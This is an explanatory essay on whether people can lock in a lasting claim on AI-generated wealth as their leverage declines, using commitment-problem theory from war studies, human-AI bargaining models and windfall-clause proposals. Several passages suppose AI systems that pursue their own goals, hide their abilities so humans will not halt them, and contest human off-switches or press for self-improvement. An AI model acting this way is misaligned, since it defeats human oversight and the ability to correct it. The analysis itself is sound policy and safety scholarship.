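# Securing a Lasting Human Share of AI Wealth Before Human Bargaining Power Declines

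## What is a secured human share, and why might human leverage decline?

A secured human share is a claim on the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) produces. People hold it whether or not anyone needs their work, and whoever owes it cannot easily cancel it. The argument for securing it early is that people can bargain now, because companies and governments still depend on ordinary people for work, taxes and consent. That dependence, and the leverage it gives people, may fade as AI takes over more of what they do.

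Imagine a citizen whose government promises her, in 2026, a yearly payment from the profits of AI companies. She is thirty, has a job, pays income tax and votes. A government that broke the promise then would have faced strikes, angry taxpayers and a lost election. By 2046, no employer wants any work she can do, the payment is most of her income, and her neighbours are in the same position. The wording of the promise hasn't changed, but the government may now face very few consequences for breaking it.

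Her payment is an entitlement, a standing claim to income, assets, services or decision rights that does not depend on the holder's work. Her leverage is what she and others like her can withhold from another party, or the losses they can impose on it, if the two sides fail to agree. The controllers are the people, companies or states that own or direct powerful AI systems. The counterparty is whoever must keep the promise, which could be the controllers or AI systems acting on goals of their own. Lock-in means making an arrangement, good or bad, very hard to reverse. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what the people concerned want. It matters which people those are, because a system perfectly aligned with its owner may do nothing for this citizen.

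### What people can withhold or impose

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI. In the model, human leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what people supply and from the losses people can impose if bargaining fails. The dependence ends when the AI can manage without people. The leverage from imposing losses can shrink even if people can still impose losses just as large, because it depends on the size of those losses relative to what the AI can produce. In practice, people have at least six sources of leverage, and automation would affect each differently.

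Labour is the form of leverage most people use. Employees can strike, quit or take their skills to a competitor, but a strike costs an employer nothing if it no longer buys the strikers' work. Wages also fund the other form of economic leverage, spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that consumers can steer what firms produce mainly because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work.

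Taxes also give citizens leverage. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to want its citizens educated, healthy and employed, and it needs a good deal of voluntary compliance to collect the money. If AI companies generate most of the revenue, that reason weakens.

Automation may reduce what people can achieve by voting, even if they keep the vote, because the vote's power has always depended partly on their labour and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. They add that a government has less to lose by rolling back civil liberties once citizens contribute little to its budget.

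People's last resort against a government is physical force. Even totalitarian governments need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and most rulers have some reason to fear a revolt. AI surveillance could detect unrest before it spreads, and rulers with autonomous weapons would not need the consent of their troops.

People can also halt deployment by declining to build a system or by switching it off. In Mohseni's model, humans who foresee worse terms later have reason to stop the transition to more capable AI. But they have to know when to stop it, and a highly capable system that expects humans to halt it may do better by hiding its abilities. It also matters who can halt deployment. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, a small group controls an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere. Even without the AI's goodwill, that group stays better off than it was before AI until the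 system is almost independent. Everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much sooner to stay better off.

Legal ownership looks like the most durable of the six, since shareholders collect dividends whether or not they are useful to anybody. But most people own very little. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) put the poorer half of American households' share of total wealth at under 3% and the top tenth's at 59%. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their property rights, so they depend on the same institutions as voters do. Whether an asset is still safer than a promised income depends as much on design as on principle.

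### Why institutions served people

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest argument that these sources could fail together. They observe that economies and states today give people a fair amount of what they want. People secure some of this deliberately, by voting, boycotting, suing and striking, but Kulveit and colleagues think most of it is a by-product of states and firms needing people. States wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. Firms wanted customers, so they made things that people would buy. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a modern economy without it.

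According to this argument, firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that do not, so income moves away from workers. States face the same pressure from rival states. Companies that profit from the change use some of their wealth to influence law and public opinion in favour of more of it. Society can therefore drift away from what people want even if no one plots a takeover and every AI follows its instructions.

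Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a worse one. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on capital, redistribution or a basic income, but they steer less and less of the economy. In the worse outcome, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-driven activity has pushed up prices. The citizen of 2046 might spend years in the milder situation, receiving her payment on time but having lost her say over whether it continues.

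Taxing AI profits and paying everyone from the proceeds would restore people's incomes, but the paper argues that it would also make them dependent on the state when the state no longer depends on them. The government would gain economic leverage over its citizens. Redistribution could still be the right policy, but the payments would need some protection that does not rely on the government's goodwill.

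Historically, being needed has never been enough to guarantee people decent treatment. Slave economies depended entirely on the people they brutalised, yet those people got almost nothing because they could not safely withhold their work. Dependence helps people only where they can organise, refuse or leave, so the historical record fits a claim about leverage better than a claim about usefulness. The argument's predictions are also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters because firms and states would go on needing people if AI stalled well short of replacing most labour.

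Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the experience of states that live on oil and minerals. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in revenue and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets its money from a resource and so doesn't depend on its people for revenue. Such a government has no financial motive to build schools beyond what the oil industry needs. Drago and Laine expect AI to put many governments and companies in that position. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and needs people to drill for it and guard the pipelines, while AI keeps improving and could eventually do that work too.

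Oil states have not all treated their people alike, however. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers who face a credible one provide welfare to keep the peace. This is evidence that resource income alone does not determine how a population fares, and that people without fiscal leverage can still do well if they have leverage of another kind. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones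 would also weaken people's ability to threaten revolt, and that a ruler who conceded welfare under threat can withdraw it when the threat passes.

Norway is an appealing model. It had a stable democracy and a competent, largely honest civil service before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident. Because the institutions came before the money, Norway's example favours early action. But by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30% of Norwegian state revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to work and pay tax, so its success cannot show that good institutions survive once that need has gone.

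### Will people stay in demand?

Many economists would dispute the first step of this argument. For two centuries, technology has created more jobs than it has destroyed, often in occupations that nobody foresaw. Barr cites supporting research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo and by David Autor, and gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over routine bookkeeping and made accountants more productive. If new human tasks keep appearing, AI will continue to depend on people, and people will keep their leverage.

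The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, bases a similar hope on comparative advantage. Because the supply of AI is limited, he argues, it makes economic sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave other work to people, even if AI would do that work better. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to deprive humans of energy to make more AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people's interest in other people to give humans a lasting edge.

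The disagreement is about who will do the new tasks. Earlier machines automated narrow activities such as weaving or arithmetic, and displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI may learn the new tasks as fast as people can move to them. We cannot settle this from history, because no earlier machine competed with people across nearly the whole range of human thought. Even a permanent role for human work would not be enough if it were small, because, as Mohseni notes, what people add to production has to be worth more than what they need to live well.

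In the United States, labour's share, the part of business output that goes to workers as compensation, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4%. On a different measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of national income goes to workers' pay and benefits.

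Most of this decline predates modern AI. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts the share between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, and Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. (This is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century, though they used another data set.) Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Economists have not agreed on a cause. The competing explanations listed in International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) are weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how statisticians record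 business income.

Total hours worked have grown by about 0.4% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In July, Barr found little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. In November, Barr still saw relatively little displacement and pointed to signs that AI was adding jobs in places, according to Reuters.

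So the optimists describe 2026 better than the pessimists do, but this is weak evidence about 2046, because both sides would predict healthy employment today. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, for example, wages rise early in automation because people become more valuable in the remaining tasks, then collapse before AI can do everything. The decline in labor's share of income does show that workers can receive a shrinking share for decades while staying fully employed, even without AI.

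### Who would have to keep the promise

If AI remains a tool, citizens have to deal with whoever controls it. This is a severe form of an old political problem, and contracts, taxes, courts and share registers can still help to some extent, because they make people and organisations answerable to others. If AI systems come to pursue their own goals, citizens will have to deal with the systems themselves. A clause in a company's charter binds its directors, but it will not get money out of an AI system that has stopped obeying them.

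Safeguards against AI systems can fail to protect people from those who control the systems. Suppose engineers build an AI that never deceives its owner and never acts without authority. It will not seize the citizen's payment for itself, but it will help the owner stop the payment if asked. This is why Mohseni writes that, where AI remains a tool, the alignment problem moves to the people in charge, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else.

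In both cases she faces a commitment problem, because a party that will later have the power and incentive to break a promise cannot make it believable now. The two cases are harder to separate in the gradual scenario, where controllers could keep formal authority while understanding and directing less and less of what their systems do. A remedy might then have to work against both counterparties at once, which very few proposals attempt.

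### Four families of proposals

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments should act before the need is plain. If governments wait until labour markets collapse, the owners of AI may be strong enough to avoid taxation and citizens too weak to insist on it. Huang and Manning reverse the old slogan to "no representation without taxation." They think basic income and company profit pledges may both come too late, and would rather spread skills and productive assets beforehand.

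The existing proposals fall into four families:

- A windfall clause is a company's binding advance promise to give away part of its profits if they reach an extreme size.
- Equity schemes give people a stake in income-producing assets, either through a sovereign wealth fund or by handing assets to each citizen, an approach called universal basic capital.
- Constitutional guarantees write an entitlement into law that an ordinary majority cannot repeal.
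- Distribution rules agreed in advance fix a formula today, such as a tax on AI profits that rises as labour's share of income falls, and leave later governments or companies to apply it.

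## Why would a stronger party abandon a bargain it made when it was weaker?

Each of these proposals asks a company, a government or an AI system to go on paying after it could safely stop. The terms of a bargain reflect what each side could do to the other when they agreed. If one side later becomes much stronger, the old terms give the weaker side more than it could now get by refusing to cooperate. The stronger side can then ask for new terms, and the weaker will probably have to accept them. This can happen even if the government that promised the citizen her yearly payment in 2026 sincerely intended to keep paying.

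The problem is worse because the weaker side can foresee it. People who expect poor terms later have a reason to use their leverage while they still have it, even if doing so harms everyone.

### Why costly conflicts happen

The standard account of this problem comes from the study of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be a settlement that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they bluff and misjudge each other, but Fearon found that they can also fail when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

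Suppose one state's army is growing, and next year the state will be able to demand more territory. It would gladly promise not to, because a promise might prevent a war this year. But no court or police force can make states keep their promises, and once the state is stronger it will have a strong incentive to demand more anyway. Its rival may therefore attack at once. In Fearon's account, the rival fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

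German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. (Fearon doesn't claim that this fear produced the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.)

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory, having earlier found it in models of coups and long civil wars. It operates when two sides are dividing a continuing stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions, while the balance of power between them is shifting. Each side must also be able to use its power to lock in a share, though doing so wastes part of the total. These conditions can also arise within a state. Powell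 notes that one US Congress cannot bind the next, and citizens face the same problem when they bargain with their government.

### An invented example

In this invented example, humans and AI divide a pie worth 1 every year, for ever. Both sides value each year's pie at nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Either side can start a conflict. The winner takes everything from then on, but the conflict permanently destroys a fifth of the pie. Humans would win with a probability of 0.6 this year and 0.1 in any later year. "AI" can mean AI systems or the people who control them, and the conflict could be a war, a forced shutdown or a general strike.

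| Outcome | Worth to humans | Worth to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict this year | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| An equal split, kept for ever | 5 | 5 |
| Conflict next year, valued next year | 0.8 | 7.2 |

Both sides prefer the equal split to a conflict this year. But next year the AI could get 7.2 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 5, and humans already know this.

The value of waiting for humans depends on who sets the later terms. The AI can give them at most this year's whole pie, worth 1. If it then dictates terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, it will leave them only the 0.8 they could get by fighting, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. Powell uses a more generous figure, the most that the rising side could credibly promise. An AI that can secure 7.2 for itself could still leave humans 2.8, so waiting might be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. To get that much, humans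 would probably have to convince the AI that they would fight next year over anything less, which would be hard. Either way, waiting is worth less than the 4.8 they could get by fighting now. Humans who understand their position therefore start the conflict, and both sides end up with less than the equal split would have given them.

In words, peaceful bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by avoiding conflict. Powell writes the condition as:

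δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value of the whole stream, and δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. M₁(t) is what the rising side could secure through conflict at time t, and M₂(t) is the same for the declining side. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 7.2 − 3.2 = 3.28 and the right-hand side is 10 − 8 = 2, so the bargain fails.

Only a large shift in power produces this result. If humans still had a 0.28 chance of winning next year, the AI could credibly promise them enough to avoid a conflict. A deal would also be possible if conflict destroyed three tenths of what the two sides are dividing, because both would have more to lose.

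The example also holds total wealth fixed, and AI might make it much larger. Suppose it grew sixfold next year, and that humans who fought and won this year would give up that growth. Waiting would then be worth 5.32 to humans even if the AI dictated the terms, and they would do better to wait. But growth only multiplies what people's remaining leverage can get them. If they had no chance of winning later, the AI could leave them nothing, however much wealth there was. As Mohseni points out, growth means that a smaller share of wealth would satisfy people, but it gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to provide it.

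### Halting the transition to stronger AI

Mohseni applies this reasoning to AI development, but replaces war with a milder act: halting the transition to more capable and independent AI. Humans and an AI first agree how to divide resources. If humans then halt the transition, both sides keep those terms. If humans let it go ahead, the two sides bargain again after the AI has become stronger.

Mohseni's Proposition 5 is that humans halt when the second bargain would give them less than the first. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. Halting can be wasteful, because the stronger AI might have produced enough to make both sides better off. If the AI could commit in the first period to the humans' share in the second, humans would never halt wastefully.

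Goodwill can substitute for commitment in this model, but only if there is a great deal of it. In one worked example, Mohseni tries 1,681 combinations of later AI independence and bargaining power. When the AI gives no weight to human welfare, humans halt wastefully in 65% of them. When the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because such an AI offers humans better terms at the start and they have more to lose by going on. The waste disappears only once the weight passes about 0.995. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on how one measures each side's gains. But the rise at 0.8 suggests that a fairly well-disposed AI, or a fairly generous company, could make the commitment problem worse.

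Mohseni therefore advises people to build commitment devices, arrangements that would hold AI to future terms, while they can still halt the transition. Agreeing on a device is itself a bargain, so its terms will reflect each side's strength at the time. If people wait until 2040 to negotiate protection for the citizen's payment, they will have to use whatever leverage they have then. The device must also bind a party that may by then be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

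The model treats humans as one party with one decision to make, which makes the citizen's position look better than it is. The government or AI company that decides for her might gain from a transition that leaves her worse off. Powell describes a similar conflict of interest within states, where a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country because victory would help the faction stay in power.

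### Are humans and AI especially prone to this?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) argues that commitment failures are unusually likely between humans and AI. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. Progress could accelerate if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Human rivals have rarely bargained during such a large and rapid shift in power.

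Some likely disputes are also about power itself. Goldstein's examples are whether humans keep an off-switch and whether AI systems may improve themselves. Any compromise on these questions changes who would win the next dispute. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded a few small islands near Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed.

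Goldstein adds that humans and AI would lack the conventions that help human enemies limit a war. In a human war, each side wants to protect its own cities and civilians, so each can spare the other's in the hope of similar treatment. AI systems may have nothing equivalent to protect.

The claim about sudden jumps is the weakest part of this case. It relies on a 2022 finding that language models abruptly improved on certain benchmarks when trained with more computing power. A jump in benchmark scores need not change anyone's chance of winning a conflict as abruptly, and Goldstein says elsewhere in the same paper that test scores don't convert into odds of victory. Steady growth in capability would support the argument just as well if it lasted long enough.

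Goldstein also limits the argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would have as little to fear from us as we have from ants, so we could learn little about them from bargaining theory. If AI remains a tool, the points about off-switches and missing civilians mostly no longer apply, but the point about speed still does, because a company or government whose AI improves quickly gains on everyone else just as quickly.

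### If power shifts slowly

An obvious objection is that people will lose their leverage gradually. If the decline takes decades, the two sides can adjust their terms a little at a time, and neither ever has to face a choice as stark as the one in the example.

A slower shift in power helps, but it does not always prevent war. Suppose humans' chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in equal steps over two years. Each step is now small enough to pass Powell's test, but humans who look two years ahead would still fight at once. Fighting would be worth 4.8 to them, while waiting would be worth only 4.17, even if the AI gave them the whole pie in both years and the most it could credibly promise afterwards. Spreading the decline over three years raises the value of waiting to 4.75, still just short of the value of fighting. Over four years it reaches 5.28, and peace becomes possible. *Preventive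 War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) shows more generally that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

Even the peaceful version of the example is a poor result for anyone who wants a lasting share. Humans take the whole pie for four years. After that, the AI can credibly promise them at most 0.28 of it a year, and they get 0.08 if the AI dictates terms.

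Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states bargaining over territory, where each gain makes a state stronger in the next round. If small transfers of land change the military odds only slightly, the states never fight, because the weaker one always prefers to give up more land. If land adds little to military strength, the states settle into a stable division in the long run. If it adds a lot, the state that starts out larger keeps taking land until the other eventually has almost nothing.

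Control of an AI economy looks more like the second case, since its owners can spend their profits on more computing power and political influence. This is a judgement about AI, not a result of the model. If it is right, a long series of small cuts endangers the citizen more than open conflict does.

History also suggests that declining powers often give way. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) notes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war and that no democracy had ever started a preventive one. Democracies facing a rising rival accommodated it, looked for allies or built up their own strength. Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop a rival from gaining power, but that was a single raid rather than a war. If voters treat AI as democracies have treated rising states, they may accept a series of worse bargains without halting its development.

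So the objection holds against the prediction of conflict when power shifts slowly compared with how heavily people discount the future, and when conflict would be costly. It shows that people can keep a substantial share only if their bargaining power stops declining early enough. In the example, the AI would keep to an equal split out of self-interest as long as humans' chance of winning never fell below 0.375, because fighting would gain it nothing.

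### Ways out

Many everyday bargains last because both parties expect to deal with each other again, but this stops working if the stronger party can eliminate the weaker one or no longer needs it. The theory offers four other remedies, and each gives a test for the proposals that follow.

The rising side could pay the other side up front. In the example, humans would need the entire first-year pie plus another 1.28. Powell's model rules that out, because nobody can hand over more than exists. A real company could avoid this limit by transferring shares, whose price reflects many years of expected profits. But if the company or the state can later cancel or dilute the shares, the recipients still depend on a promise. Up-front payment works only if people can spend what they receive, or put it out of the stronger party's reach, before the balance of power changes.

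Slowing the shift would give the two sides more time to trade. Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. Anyone proposing a slowdown has to say how long it would last and what would be different when it ended. A permanent slowdown would be a permanent burden, and Powell shows that a state may prefer a war to paying for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would push the United States into war or dictatorship.

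A more direct remedy is for the rising side to give up some of its future power as well as some of its income. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that if two fully informed sides can negotiate over the sources of their strength, no shift in power leads to war, however large or fast. States sometimes make such bargains, withdrawing troops from borders or destroying missiles under treaties, and some scholars see the extension of the vote as a similar transfer within a country. For AI, the equivalent might be a human-held off-switch or a public veto over new data centres. These transfers can be reconciled with Goldstein's point that bargains over power are the hardest to strike, because their direction matters. An off-switch in human hands shrinks the coming shift in power, while a right for AI to improve itself enlarges it.

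The rising side may still refuse. Chadefaux finds that third parties and domestic politics can make such transfers too damaging, and that some kinds of power are hard to trade. Third parties are an obvious problem for AI, because a company or country that restrained its systems to reassure its citizens would weaken itself against competitors. Any proposal should be judged by whether it leaves people able to stop or punish a breach, because otherwise they receive money only while the other side chooses to send it.

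If a reliable outside enforcer existed, it could hold the stronger party to the bargain. Courts can do this to companies for now because they can seize a company's assets, but only while the state is stronger than the company and willing to act. No comparable authority exists above a government to enforce its promises to its own citizens. And if AI systems do the enforcing, Mohseni argues, people depend on how much those systems care about them. Anyone who proposes relying on enforcement therefore has to explain why the enforcer would still be strong enough to act in 2046, and why it would side with citizens.

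## Can companies bind themselves to share future windfall profits?

A company could sign a windfall clause today, committing it to share future windfall profits, but a court might be unable to enforce the clause once the company had become one of the richest organisations on earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out how it might operate.

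### Who would owe what

Companies that build or use advanced AI would sign voluntarily. Each would contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. As the other party to the contract, the distributor could sue if the company failed to pay. The citizen from the earlier example could not sue the company, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some or all individuals sue over how the distributor manages the money. They also suggest giving an outside group the right to monitor and sue the distributor, because usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers, and attorneys general have little incentive to do it.

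The amount a company owes depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. A threshold fixed in dollars would lose its meaning if AI made the economy much larger. The rates work like tax brackets, and O'Keefe and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The last column shows what a company earning 2% of GWP would owe.

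| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of profits in this bracket owed | Owed by a company earning 2% of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1–10% | 20% | 0.2% of GWP |
| 10–100% | 50% | nothing |

The total is 0.209% of gross world product (GWP), or a little over 10% of the company's profits. These thresholds are so high that when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of GWP.

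In their main example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), and owes $488 billion for the year. No charity has ever had an annual income that large, but shared equally among ten billion people, it would come to about $49 each. A company earning a tenth of gross world product would owe about $485 per person. At these rates, a clause could pay for a lot of medicine in poor countries, but it could not replace people's wages.

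### Why signing is cheap, for a while

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what a company would give up by signing in 2019. They assume a 1% chance that it will earn the $5 trillion by 2060 and then owe $488 billion every year forever. At a 10% annual discount rate, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it.

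The legal argument for the clause also depends mostly on its low expected cost. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's best interests. Delaware courts allow reasonable charitable gifts, using the federal tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. A payment under the clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that did not make the grant unreasonable in 2005.

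Shareholders who objected would probably have to sue within three years of the contract's signing, because Delaware courts do not treat each payment under it as a new wrong. A court would also be reluctant to take away the contractual rights of a distributor that had done nothing improper. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

Both arguments weaken as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same company had a 10% chance of earning the same profits in ten years, the promise's expected cost would be about $170 billion. Few boards would commit that much for goodwill, and those that did would find it harder to defend to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason.

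### How a signatory could avoid paying

A company that owed $488 billion a year would save money by spending almost any smaller sum to escape the debt. It might assign the profits to a subsidiary or a new parent company, much as American firms have moved their legal home abroad to cut their taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent and count the whole group's profits wherever it earned them, so that moving headquarters would not change the amount due. The company might also try to pay its shareholders first. The law would prevent this only if the clause is legally binding, because dividends can come only out of what remains after a company's debts.

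It is harder to stop a company from selling its AI to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least the technology's full value. This deterrent works if everyone already knows that value. But a company that sold early, for less than 0.1% of GWP, could owe nothing on the sale, and the buyer would owe nothing afterwards.

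Renegotiation may be easier than any of these, though O'Keefe and colleagues say little about it. The parties to a contract can usually change it if both agree, so the company would only have to persuade the distributor. A distributor facing years of litigation against a much richer opponent might reasonably settle for less. The only formal process O'Keefe and colleagues describe for changing the clause involves an independent body that could let a suitable tax replace it.

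They worry most about a signatory too powerful to sue, which could win every case or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a record of enforcing their judgments, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. But they concede that a single contract cannot preserve the rule of law, so the commitment problem remains.

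### Would competing companies join, and stay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) identifies a self-interested reason for companies to sign a windfall clause. If the winner of a race to build powerful AI must share its windfall profits, losing is less bad, so every company can be more careful.

They add the clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, how much the losers get depends on "enmity". At 0, a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as the disaster. The clause takes effect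 only once every competitor has signed.

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival's, the leader in the model chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If all the companies value a donated dollar as much as 60 cents they keep, requiring the winner to donate about 53% of the prize makes the leader choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79, because winning for certain and donating part of the prize is worth more to it than a 60% chance of keeping the whole prize. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.55.

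Companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues find that companies will accept less attractive terms when there are more competitors, when the competitors are closely matched and when enmity between them is high.

A company might sign a clause before anyone knew who was ahead, then want to leave once it found out. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would rarely happen, because on average companies that know their positions often have even more reason to join. But that average obscures the incentives of the leader, the company that would have to pay. A leader with a big enough advantage is fully safe without a clause, so it can only lose by pledging. In their central case, with two companies, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the equations imply that the leader is that far ahead in 56% of races. If the companies had pledged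 the entire prize, again valuing donations at 60%, the leader would prefer no clause in about 72% of races.

Leaders that gain from a clause may still want a weaker one. In the worked example, the leader gets a payoff of 0.79 by pledging 53% of the prize but only 0.6 by pledging all of it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this pressure and leave renegotiation to later research. Their model also ends with the race and assumes that the winner pays. By then the clause has already made the race safer, which is what the winner wanted from it.

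### Could a clause make racing worse?

The model assumes that winners and losers put the same value on the donated money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that this may not hold, because chief executives would probably decide where the donations went. Without a clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company has a claim on 10% of its profits. A clause that donates half the profits would cut her share to 5% but let her direct the donated half to causes she chooses, which could include political ones. She might well prefer that. Her rivals, who may detest her politics, would then have more reason to race, and ordinary investors with pensions in index funds would receive less.

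The usual reply is that the company need not control the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch possible distributors, including a "Windfall Trust" that would receive the payments automatically and hold them in equal shares for every living person, or perhaps every adult. Beneficiaries could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties. The plan could also include several trusts in different countries, with payments stopping to any that a government seized.

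Larks agrees that companies would have less incentive to race if they all named the same beneficiaries in advance. But in 2023 Larks knew of no signatory that had created a legally binding trust, and expected managers to have a lot of influence over the design of any trust a signatory did create. The objection is strong against a vaguely worded clause but fairly weak if the clause names an independent trust from the start.

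Investors may also prefer companies that have promised nothing, which would put signatories at a competitive disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and keep the right to issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. This would help signatories raise money, but it would also let them reduce the public's portion each time they did so.

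### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI has come closest to testing whether a company can bind itself to share windfall profits. It began as a nonprofit and set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to attract investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the business (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI also warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

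OpenAI may have started to loosen the caps before it removed them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online essay, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. Twenty such increases would raise a cap of 100 times to more than 3,800 times.

In May 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees in a letter that ordinary shares would replace the caps (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the caps had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. The restructuring took effect that October and lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital (Fortune, 2025).

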